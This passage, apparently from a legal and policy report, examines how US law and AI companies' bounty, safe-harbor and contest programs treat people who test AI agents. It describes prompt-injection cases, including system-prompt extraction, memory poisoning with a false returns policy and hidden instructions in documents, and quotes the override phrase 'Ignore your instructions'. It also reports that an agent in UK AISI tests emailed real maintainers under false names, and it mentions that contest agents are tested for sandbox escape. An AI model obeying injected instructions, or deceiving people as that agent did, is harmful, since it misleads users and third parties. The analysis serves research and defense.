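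Microsoft's rewards also favor familiar security flaws. A tester who gets Copilot to run an attacker's code can earn $30,000, but "inference manipulation", Microsoft's category for steering a model's responses, earns at most $8,000. Microsoft limited the bounty for Copilot in Word, Outlook and other work software to participants in a single hacking event, which ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026. Serious flaws in that software may still earn a reward under the company's general program, which now covers all its products and some third-party code, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*.

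None of these programs would pay someone for talking the shoe shop's agent into a late refund. Yet in an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, used an abusable refund process as an example of what people still find more reliably than AI tools do. Security testers call this a business logic flaw, meaning that the software works as built but lets people abuse the business's own process. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 72% of respondents named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. A shop that wanted such reports would need its own program, which is a service HackerOne sells.

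### How many companies have a policy

The best available figures are for companies rather than individual agents. Piao and colleagues found no channel for reporting flaws at 96 (36%) of the 264 AI companies they studied. Only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Where policies addressed particular kinds of flaw, they put prompt injection in scope 71% of the time, jailbreaking 27% and hallucination (invented facts) 17%.

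Coverage has probably improved since that 2025 study. Sprague told Zorz that the number of programs with AI systems in scope had doubled in two years, and that valid reports of AI flaws had risen 222%. Those figures come from a company that benefits from the growth of bug bounties, but they are consistent with the new programs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Piao and colleagues left out companies that merely install a chatbot on their websites, as the shoe shop has done, so most operators are missing from the count. Large operators may do better than the AI companies in the study, since earlier research it cites found bug bounties at 72% of Fortune 100 companies. A bank's general disclosure policy might well cover its agent, but a small shop may never have heard of such policies.

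Asking for permission can also be slow. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies behind the 30 agents in their index four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% had responded at all by publication, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments. If companies are that slow to answer academics checking facts, a stranger asking to attack their agent is unlikely to get a quick reply.

### The safe-harbor proposal and HackerOne's version

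A safe harbor is a promise not to pursue testers who follow stated conditions. It matters most to people who test without hoping for a reward. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and 22 co-authors proposed one for AI research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. One co-author was Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney had banned.

Longpre's group reviewed seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that existing safe harbors mostly protected people looking for traditional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to accounts. People who tested a model for hate speech or misinformation usually had no such protection. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their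 rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

A post by some of the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes two partial exceptions. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if testers appropriately disclosed what they found, but it made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. This is some evidence that companies will change their policies when researchers press them.

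The group's evidence that companies deter research is less systematic. They knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They also acknowledged that they collected experiences only from people who had chosen to do safety research, so they missed anyone who had given up on it.

The proposal has a legal half and a technical half. In the legal half, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers. It treats their work as authorized, waives conflicting terms of service and speaks up for them if someone else sues. In return, researchers keep to the systems in scope, avoid harming users, delete any private data they come across and keep flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A court can check afterwards whether researchers kept these commitments, so attackers would gain little by calling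 themselves researchers. The promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, because a company has no power to waive criminal law.

Under the technical half, companies also promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. This promise is harder to keep, because an automated filter has to decide during the test whether to block the researcher. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* suggests letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers in advance, and having companies review suspensions through a transparent appeals process. Advance vetting would suit academics but would probably have done little for Southen, who works in film. An appeals process would have helped him more.

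In January 2026, HackerOne released the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text for companies that resembles the legal half. It declares good-faith AI research to be "authorized activity", a term that matters under US computer-crime law. It protects research only on a system that the company owns or controls, and only if the tester reports the research to the company while the program is active. A journalist who publishes without telling the company is therefore not protected, and someone who waits until the program has closed to report may not be either.

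The company then makes promises about its own conduct:

- It exempts the research from terms of service that would interfere with it, "on a limited basis".
- It will not sue the tester or report them, even if they bypass technical protections on the system.
- If someone else brings legal action, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith. The tester has to ask for this, and the company need only share what information it has. It does not offer to pay for a lawyer.

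The definition of good-faith research covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", whereas the US Justice Department's good-faith policy, which uses similar wording, covers only security flaws. Under the broader definition, a campaigner could check whether an agent refuses more refunds to people who write poor English, even though this isn't a security flaw. But testers must design their work to avoid any harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results "primarily" to promote the safety or security of the system or its users. A campaigner who mainly wants a new law, or a journalist who mainly wants a story, might have to argue that they meet the last condition.

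HackerOne says a tester may fall outside the definition by, for example, withholding findings until the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, extracting sensitive data or duplicating the system to build a competitor. Anyone unsure about a test should ask the company first.

For agents, the most important limit is that a company cannot authorize tests on AI systems belonging to third parties, who do not have to honor its promises. The text would probably protect a test of the 30-day rule if the shoe shop adopted it, since the shop controls the agent's instructions and tools. Jailbreaking the underlying model would still need the developer's permission.

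HackerOne's text also leaves out most of the technical half. A company that adopts it does not promise to keep a tester's account open or to restore it, though a tester could argue that the exemption from the terms should rule out a suspension for breaking them. Nor does the text provide an independent reviewer to decide whether research was in good faith. The lack of one was among Longpre's main complaints about the older policies.

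HackerOne's customers can adopt the text and display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so testers can quickly check whether a company has adopted it. Neither CyberScoop nor Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* named a company that had. Help Net Security described HackerOne's 2022 safe harbor for traditional software as widely adopted, so the newer text may spread in the same way. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own security research programs.

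### Contests and invited evaluators

Contests avoid many of these problems by giving people simulated agents to attack. Gray Swan, a company that stress-tests models for AI developers, relaunched its public contest site, the Arena, in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's largest competition so far offered $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and the company released new scenarios each week until November 2. Challenges for beginners run between the big competitions.

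Contestants work in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep an agent's actions away from real people and systems. Gray Swan tests whether agents can escape and monitors what they do. A human must direct each agent, and Gray Swan bars contestants who ignore an agent's misbehavior. These precautions look sensible because an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests emailed real software maintainers under false names.

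The Arena accepts people without credentials, and the top performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. But indirect attacks on agents take more technical skill than arguing with a chatbot. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack the leading models had shrunk. A successful attack in the Arena is weak evidence that the same trick would work on the shoe shop's agent, which has its own instructions and refund limit.

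Developers also choose outside testers themselves. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI selects the members of its red-team network from applicants and commissions work from them, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, through which the company works with universities and regional experts. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would help test its defenses during an internal "security sprint".

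A few evaluators now work inside AI developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described similar arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. This access could reveal problems that nobody could find through a chat window. But the developers choose the evaluators, and the evaluators have no particular reason to examine an agent that a shop has built on a developer's model.

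### The agents left out

Even on the developers' own products, the public programs leave out many failures that ordinary users are likely to notice, such as invented facts and offensive answers. Piao and colleagues compared companies' policies with 320 reported AI incidents and found that the policies concentrated on technical flaws, while most of the incidents concerned content. A journalist who wants to know how often a company's agent misstates the law will rarely find a bounty program that covers such errors.

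The larger gap is among agents that operators build on someone else's model or platform. Google's general bounty covers, in principle, web services that Google or its sister companies own and that handle reasonably sensitive data, so a shop's agent isn't covered just because it runs on Gemini. Microsoft's bounty for its work software excluded flaws in user-created agents with an insecure design. These limits matter because 13 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied are enterprise products, mostly tools that businesses use to build their own workflows. The maker may reward a tester for finding a flaw in the tool, but each business is usually responsible for flaws in how it set the tool up. If the business has no disclosure policy, a tester who wants permission has to write and ask for it.

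## When a prompt counts as unauthorized access under US law

A tester who asks a shop for permission and gets no reply may break the shop's terms by going ahead, which is normally a civil matter. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is more serious because it creates federal crimes and also lets victims sue. Congress passed it in 1984 to deal with people who break into computers, and it has no exemption for research, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). American courts have not settled whether it covers someone who uses prompts to make an AI agent misbehave.

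### What the statute forbids

Section 1030(a)(2)(C) applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information from a protected computer. Courts treat almost any computer connected to the internet as protected, which includes the shoe shop's server. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar note in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024) that merely looking at data probably counts as obtaining information.

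Section 1030(a)(5) deals with damage, and has three branches:

- (A) covers knowingly sending a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorization. The sender need not have entered the computer.
- (B) covers intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage.
- (C) covers the same kind of access where it causes damage and loss, even if the person was not reckless.

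Damage means harm to the "integrity or availability" of data, software or a computer system. Courts have generally held that a leak alone is not damage. Branches (B) and (C) also do not cover people who only exceed their authorized access, so they rarely apply to a customer who was allowed to use the chat window.

A private party can usually sue only if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year, with exceptions for rarer harms such as physical injury. A first offense under (a)(2) is normally a misdemeanor, with up to a year in prison. It can become a felony, with up to five years, if the information is worth more than $5,000 or the person acted for private financial gain. That last condition might apply to someone who tests uninvited in the hope of a bounty.

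### Gates up or down

Until 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a rule about how to use a computer exceeded a person's authorized access. Siva Kumar and colleagues warned in 2020 that testing an AI system in breach of its terms of service might violate the CFAA, depending on where the case was heard.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, had used his own valid login to look up a license plate for money in an FBI sting. The court ruled for him, six to three. It held that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as files, folders or databases. Looking at permitted information for a bad reason is not enough. The court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter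 an area. Van Buren was allowed into the area he searched, so he had not exceeded his authorized access.

A good motive does not help a tester under this approach either. Albert and colleagues point out that someone who deliberately gets past a login has intentionally accessed the computer, even if they only wanted to make it safer.

The court left open, in a footnote, whether only technology can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that the decision did not completely resolve the earlier split. If a written rule could close a gate, violating OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing might be a crime as well as a breach of contract.

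*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* supports the opposite view. hiQ, a data company, copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this probably did not violate the CFAA because no password protected the profiles. Sacharoff called the ruling a "bombshell" because courts had previously considered that test without committing to it. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in 2022, after *Van Buren*. An agent that anyone can use without logging in looks much like a public profile. But hiQ lost on contract grounds and accepted a $500,000 judgment, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

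A demand to stop matters more when access requires a login. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had given Power Ventures their Facebook logins. The Ninth Circuit held that the company's access became unauthorized once it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. If the shoe shop offers its agent only to signed-in customers, a tester who receives such a letter should stop.

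*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), earlier known as *Sandvig v. Sessions*, is the most useful precedent for people who test for discrimination. Two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fake accounts on employment websites to see whether the sites treated people differently. They knew this would break the sites' terms, so they asked a court to rule on the CFAA before they started. A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., held that violating public websites' terms in this way was not a crime under the access provision, and dismissed the case as moot. On that reasoning, a campaigner could pose as customers with good and poor English to compare the refund agent's decisions. But other courts need not follow the ruling, and it did not protect the researchers from a contract claim.

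### Four kinds of prompt injection

Albert and colleagues apply these rules to direct and indirect injection, and distinguish attacks that only retrieve information from those that do harm. They conclude that the case for liability is reasonable in many situations but rarely certain. The table gives their answers, with invented examples.

| Attack | Invented example | Access offense, (a)(2)(C) | Damage offenses, (a)(5) |
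|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, retrieves information | A customer gets the refund agent to print its system prompt | Almost certain if the person had no right to use the agent at all; unclear if they did | Unlikely, because a leak is not damage |
| Indirect, retrieves information | Hidden text in a warranty document makes the agent send an honest customer's address to a stranger | Less likely, because the honest customer did the accessing, and did so unknowingly | Unlikely, because a leak is not damage |
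| Direct, does harm | A customer gets a false returns policy into the agent's memory, and it misleads later customers | Possible if the attack also obtains information, with the same doubt about people allowed to use the agent | Likely under (A) if the attack disrupts or degrades the service for others |
| Indirect, does harm | Text on a web page corrupts the memory of agents that read it | Uncertain; a court would have to treat the innocent user as a mere conduit | Possible under (A), with doubts about intent and about who sent the command |

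Albert and colleagues also suggest that branch (C) could cover a leak if the attacker had no right to use the system and the company spent money responding. They quote the branch as covering "damage or loss", but the statutory wording is "damage and loss", so a leak that causes no damage should fall outside it.

The threshold for damage is low once an attack affects other people. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union's campaign of calls and emails disrupted a homebuilder's communications. The appeals court held that this could be damage under branch (A) because it reduced the company's ability to use its systems. It rejected the claims under (B) and (C) because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked authorization to contact it. Similarly, a tester may be allowed to message a public chat window, but not to send so many messages that customers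 can't get through. Branch (A) requires intent to cause damage, however, so an accidental slowdown is less risky than a deliberate one.

Lasting harm may be harder to prove. Albert and colleagues note that models behave in ways their developers did not foresee, so a company might struggle to show that a particular prompt caused a later fault. This is less of a problem with agents that store what they learn. If an agent's memory contains a false returns policy along with the tester's name and the time, the cause is fairly clear.

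### What counts as an area of an AI agent

The hardest case, which is also very common, is a customer who is allowed to use the chat window and gets the agent to reveal something it was supposed to withhold. Under *Van Buren*, the outcome depends on whether the information was in an area off limits to the customer, but a language model has no obvious files or folders to mark off such an area.

Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two readings of "exceeding authorized access." Some passages describe it as *entering* a forbidden area, which a customer who only types into the chat window has not done. Albert and colleagues compare this customer to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages describe it as *obtaining* information located in an off-limits area. Under that reading, the customer could be liable without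 entering the area, and a court might even decide that a safety filter was enough to put the information off limits.

They also say that treating a model as one large database, with no separate areas, would increase liability. It seems more likely to reduce it, because under *Van Buren* a customer who is allowed into the only area is allowed into everything inside it.

The question is easier to answer for an agent than for a chatbot with no tools, because an agent is connected to ordinary computer systems that do have separate areas. For example, a tester might get any of three things from the shoe shop's agent.

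A tester who gets a late refund from an agent obtains money rather than information, and does not have to enter a new part of the system to do so. The offense of unauthorized access therefore fits this case poorly, though fraud laws may cover it well.

The law is less clear when a customer gets the model to reveal its system prompt. The shop's software has put the prompt in the same text as the customer's message, and the model repeats it without the customer opening a file. The prompt's only protection may be an instruction not to reveal it, which the model sometimes ignores. It is hard to call that a closed gate, although a court that followed the "obtaining" reading could do so.

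Another customer's order carries the most legal risk of the three. It is a record in a database, and the shop's website requires a login so that customers can see only their own orders, which is close to the court's examples. A tester could argue that the agent, not the tester, opened the record, or that the gate was never down if the agent would show the order to anyone who asked. A court might well reject both arguments if the tester had set out to get someone else's data.

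### Whether a model's refusal is a gate

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, thinks prompt injection is often hacking. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), he argues that *Van Buren* made technological barriers decisive, and that an AI system's content restrictions are such barriers because they are code that separates permitted from forbidden output. In his view, anyone who knowingly bypasses that code gains unauthorized access, even if the model generates the forbidden text instead of retrieving it, because the person obtains information either way. A strange string of characters added to a prompt can help show that the person acted intentionally.

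The term "code-based restriction" fits some AI safeguards better than others. It fits a filter that checks messages before or after they reach the model, because the filter is a separate program. It fits a model's own refusal less well, because refusal is a tendency acquired in training, and no line of code specifies which requests the model must reject. More importantly, both safeguards control what the model produces, not which parts of the computer a person may enter. Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, answers that the attacker reaches "portions of the AI" that the developers did not authorize. But permitted and forbidden requests go through the same model, so it is hard to say where those portions are.

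*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the opposite view and calls it "a stretch" to treat such prompting as hacking under the CFAA. On this view, the user asked a question and the model answered it, without the user spoofing a password or bypassing an actual code restriction. Using the answer to attack another website may be a crime, but using the AI to get it was not. This reading seems closer to *Van Buren*, at least for a jailbreak that only produces text.

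Kilovaty's better argument compares prompt injection with SQL injection. Kerr (2016), a law professor who writes about computer crime, considers SQL injection unauthorized and illegal because it goes against the software's intended function and breaks accepted norms about how people reach information on a server. The idea of intended function goes back to the prosecution of Robert Morris for releasing the Morris worm. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 partly because he had used email and another program in ways unrelated to their intended function.

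The comparison with SQL injection works for some prompts and not others. A chat window is supposed to accept commands, unlike a web form for an address. Someone who asks a refund agent for a refund, even dishonestly, is using it roughly as the shop intended. The comparison is weaker still because, as David C points out, language models do not separate commands from data, so the attacker has not crossed a boundary that the software normally enforces. But NIST warns that attackers can sometimes use a conversation to run their own commands on an operator's database. Such an attack does what SQL injection does, and it would be odd for the law to treat it more leniently because the attacker wrote in English.

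Kerr also distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump". For example, a password is a real barrier, and a box asking visitors to confirm that they are over 18 is a speed bump. Kilovaty admits that this distinction is hard to apply to AI. A refusal that disappears when the user rephrases the question looks like a speed bump. A filter looks more like a real barrier if almost no one can get past it and the developer offers $35,000 to anyone who does. But a tester often can't tell which kind they are facing until they have tried to get past it, and by then they may already have committed a crime.

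To avoid this, Kilovaty suggests focusing more on the person's intent and the danger of what the model produces, and wants prosecutors to pursue only a limited set of harmful cases. That would spare most researchers, but it would require changing the law, since the access offense depends on authorization, not on how dangerous the information is. The statute's felony threshold also fits these cases poorly. As Kilovaty notes, the threshold depends on what the information is worth, and there is no obvious way to price malware that a model wrote on request.

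### Instructions left for someone else's agent

Indirect injection may escape the CFAA for a different reason. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the attacker never passes through a gate. The attacker writes instructions on their own page, which the victim's agent is allowed to read, and the agent then uses the victim's valid login. The agent can't supply the criminal intent. Branch (A) might cover the attacker if ordinary English on a web page counts as a "command". A prosecutor would also have to show that the attacker caused its transmission, even though the agent decided what to read and do.

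The gap is probably smaller than this suggests, at least in criminal cases. A separate federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes a person who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. Reading a stranger's email without permission can be a crime, so getting the stranger's agent to read it and send the results could be one too. Albert and colleagues call treating an innocent user as the attacker's tool a novel theory, but people have long been held legally responsible for programs that act without further instructions, as Morris was for his worm, which he did not direct to each computer it entered.

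That statute does not extend to civil suits, where the gap may be real. Khanna would close it by rewriting "exceeds authorized access" to cover agents that an attacker has hijacked, and by requiring companies that deploy agents to take reasonable care against injection. The duty of care has a precedent in a 2003 case, in which the clothing company Guess settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had failed to protect customers from SQL injection. The new definition would need more careful drafting, because if it covered every agent that departs from its user's goals, it might also cover researchers who plant instructions for agents they own.

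A tester can easily reduce the legal risk by placing the instructions where only their own agent will read them, so that no stranger's account is involved. Instructions on a public page could affect anyone.

### The free-speech defense

A prompt is also speech, so testers may have a First Amendment defense. Albert and colleagues think a court would be reluctant to punish someone under branch (A) for typing a plain sentence such as "Ignore your instructions", because reading the statute that way could restrict a great deal of protected speech. Courts often read statutes narrowly to avoid such constitutional problems.

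The closest precedent is a 2008 dispute in which Boston's transit authority tried to stop three MIT students from giving a talk about flaws in its fare system. The authority argued the talk would itself be a "transmission" that could damage its computers. At a hearing, Judge George O'Toole said this reading was probably wrong and that "information" in branch (A) meant something technical, like the code and commands listed beside it. The case settled without a written opinion on the point.

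O'Toole's comments are more helpful to a tester who publishes a finding than to one who carries out an attack, because the students were talking to an audience, while a person who types "refund order 4417" wants a machine to act. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that courts give less protection to language that works as an instruction to a computer, and that earlier free-speech challenges to the CFAA have not been very successful. The First Amendment also does not protect fraud committed in plain English. A First Amendment defense is therefore most promising for prompts that only get a model to say something.

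### The agent's user is the one who accesses

A federal appeals court first applied the CFAA to an AI agent in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter before suing in November 2025. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued, reasoning that customers' permission to use their accounts could not replace Amazon's.

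On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out that order in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers. The court held that only a person can "access" a computer under the CFAA and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who accessed Amazon. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. It worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

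ACLU (2026) and the Knight First Amendment Institute had urged the court to reject liability, arguing that it would chill journalism and research. But the ruling does not give researchers a general right to test. The judges wrote that they did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They limited their holding to the word "access" and the facts of the case, and decided only whether Amazon was likely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker contacts the website directly, might lead to a different result. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments below McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on his blog.

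On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The lawsuit continues in the trial court.

The court did not consider testers, so applying the case to them requires inference. If the person who directs an AI tool is the one who accesses a computer, a tester who tells the shoe shop's agent to fetch another customer's order can't blame the agent. An article in JOLT Digest supports a similar conclusion, arguing that courts should presume that an agent has the access rights of the person whose task it is doing. The tester has no right to see other customers' orders, so under that presumption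 an agent working for the tester would have no right to see them either.

A cautious tester should assume that a court would treat the agent's search as the tester's own. The tester could argue that they are more like Perplexity than like the shopper. The court held that sending instructions to a tool is not, by itself, entry to the servers that the tool visits. The tester only sent words to a chat window, and the shop's own software opened the database. This argument has some force, but Perplexity never contacted Amazon's servers, whereas the tester's messages go straight to the shop's. Perplexity was also helping account holders use their own accounts.

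The inference is stronger when testers use their own agent. If a tester tells Comet to open the shop's chat window and try 200 different excuses for a late refund, the tester is Comet's user, in the same position as the Amazon shopper.

### Whether the operator lost $5,000

Even if a tester did exceed authorized access, the operator usually needs at least $5,000 in losses to sue under the CFAA. For example, suppose a tester gets the refund agent to reveal another customer's order and reports it to the shop. Staff spend 12 hours reading logs and working out what leaked, which costs $1,800 at $150 an hour. They spend another 28 hours rewriting the system prompt and adding a check before the agent can open an order. The total of $6,000 is enough to sue if all 40 hours count, since the threshold at that rate is just over 33 hours.

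The first 12 hours have a good chance of counting as loss, which the CFAA defines as "any reasonable cost to any victim", including the cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage. In *United States v. Middleton* (2000), the Ninth Circuit allowed a company to count the time of salaried employees, even though it would have paid them anyway. But the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the statute's definitions focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A tester could argue that time spent checking the logs doesn't qualify if the leak broke nothing.

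The other 28 hours are more doubtful. *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) examines whether the cost of fixing a disclosed flaw counts as loss. The definition includes restoring a system "to its condition prior to the offense", but the refund agent had this flaw before the tester arrived, so fixing it makes the agent better than it was. The shop would answer that the definition covers "any reasonable cost" and that no sensible business would leave the flaw open after someone had exploited it. The tester seems to have the better argument, because if the cost of the fix counted, reporting a serious flaw could create the loss that allowed the shop to sue, and a tester who kept quiet would be safer.

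An operator might also be able to combine its costs with those of other companies, because the statute refers to loss to "1 or more persons". If the developer spent 22 hours on its own investigation at the same rate, its $3,300 and the shop's $1,800 would come to $5,100. Lost revenue counts only if it results from an interruption of service, which should exclude sales lost because customers read about the flaw in a newspaper.

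*Amazon v. Perplexity* leaves the issue open. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the trial court found that Amazon met the threshold. The Ninth Circuit never reviewed that finding because it had already decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

### Federal policy and state prosecutors

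Prosecutors can bring a misdemeanor charge under the access offense without showing a $5,000 loss. Testers' main protection from federal charges is a May 2022 Justice Department policy that tells federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

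The policy helps a researcher who checks whether the refund agent leaks addresses. It may not help one who checks whether the agent gives bad legal advice, because that may not be a security flaw. A separate part of the policy could help the second researcher. In it, the department said that breaking a website's terms, or creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, would not be enough on its own to justify federal charges. That covers much of what Wilson and Mislove wanted to do.

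The policy still appears to be in force, but testers should check section 9-48.000 of the department's Justice Manual before relying on it, because the department can change the policy without Congress's approval. Albert and colleagues warned that it "could change tomorrow". The policy only guides federal prosecutors. It doesn't give testers a legal defense, and it doesn't stop companies from suing under the CFAA, even when the tester had good intentions.

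It doesn't bind state prosecutors either, and Kerr notes that all fifty states have their own laws against unauthorized access. California's law, section 502 of its penal code, covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. It defines access to include giving input to a computer's logical functions, which describes typing a prompt fairly well. Albert and colleagues call the law very similar to the CFAA, and the Ninth Circuit held that Amazon's claims under the two laws "rise and fall together". But a company can sue under California's law without showing a $5,000 loss, so the shop's $1,800 might be enough. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit also held that a person with a valid login can violate the California law by taking data without permission, so Van Buren's defense might have failed there.

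State officials have threatened people who found flaws by much simpler means than prompt injection. In 2021 a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a public Missouri state website, told the state, and held the story until officials had protected the data. The governor called the reporter a hacker and referred the matter to prosecutors. About four months later, the county prosecutor declined to bring charges.

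## Other claims a tester can face in US courts

A company can sue a tester without relying on the CFAA or its own terms of service. Trade-secret law protects some confidential business information, copyright law prohibits bypassing certain technical locks, and a test can also break fraud or privacy law. In 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, brought several of these claims against rivals it accused of trying to extract its system prompt.

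### When a system prompt is a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law, protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The shoe shop's 30-day refund rule doesn't qualify if it's on the shop's website. The instruction to ask a person about refunds above $200 is more likely to qualify, because a fraudster would profit from knowing to ask for $199. A long prompt that a company has spent months refining is more likely still.

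The owner must also show misappropriation, and Bush and Gray set out the statutory test in *Prompt Injection Hacking*. Someone misappropriates a secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by "improper means", or by disclosing or using a secret obtained that way. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one, and "espionage through electronic or other means". They do not include reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it), independent derivation or any other lawful way of getting the information.

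### OpenEvidence's three lawsuits

OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in February 2025. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, opened an account with the professional ID number of someone in Florida. In November 2024 he allegedly sent dozens of prompts meant to make OpenEvidence's tool reveal its system prompt. Several combined a medical question with a request for the system prompt. The complaint compares ordinary testing of a rival's product to tasting its soda, and prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe.

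OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie had obtained the system prompt, but only "on information and belief", a lawyers' phrase for something the plaintiff suspects but can't yet prove. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) focused on this lack of proof, describing a single 15-minute chat in which the tool kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Pathway argued that the Act does not cover a failed attempt, and that OpenEvidence had not identified a secret because it had never shown the prompt to the court, even under seal. Pathway also noted that some leading AI companies, such as Anthropic, publish their system prompts.

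In June 2025 OpenEvidence brought similar suits against Veracity Health and Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade Secrets*, OpenEvidence accused Doximity's engineers of posing as doctors. Doximity answered, by Bush and Gray's account, that the information was not secret because OpenEvidence itself had alleged that "any member of the public could easily" get it by asking. (Their alert cites the Pathway docket for Doximity's prompts and this defense, but the Pathway complaint lists different prompts, and Pathway's motion attacks the trade-secret claim on other grounds.)

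The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asked whether details that a model freely gives out can still be a trade secret. They probably can't be if a plain question is enough to get them. But if the model refuses every time, as Pathway said OpenEvidence's model did, nobody has taken the secret. A trade secret claim is strongest when a model usually refuses and someone eventually gets past the refusal.

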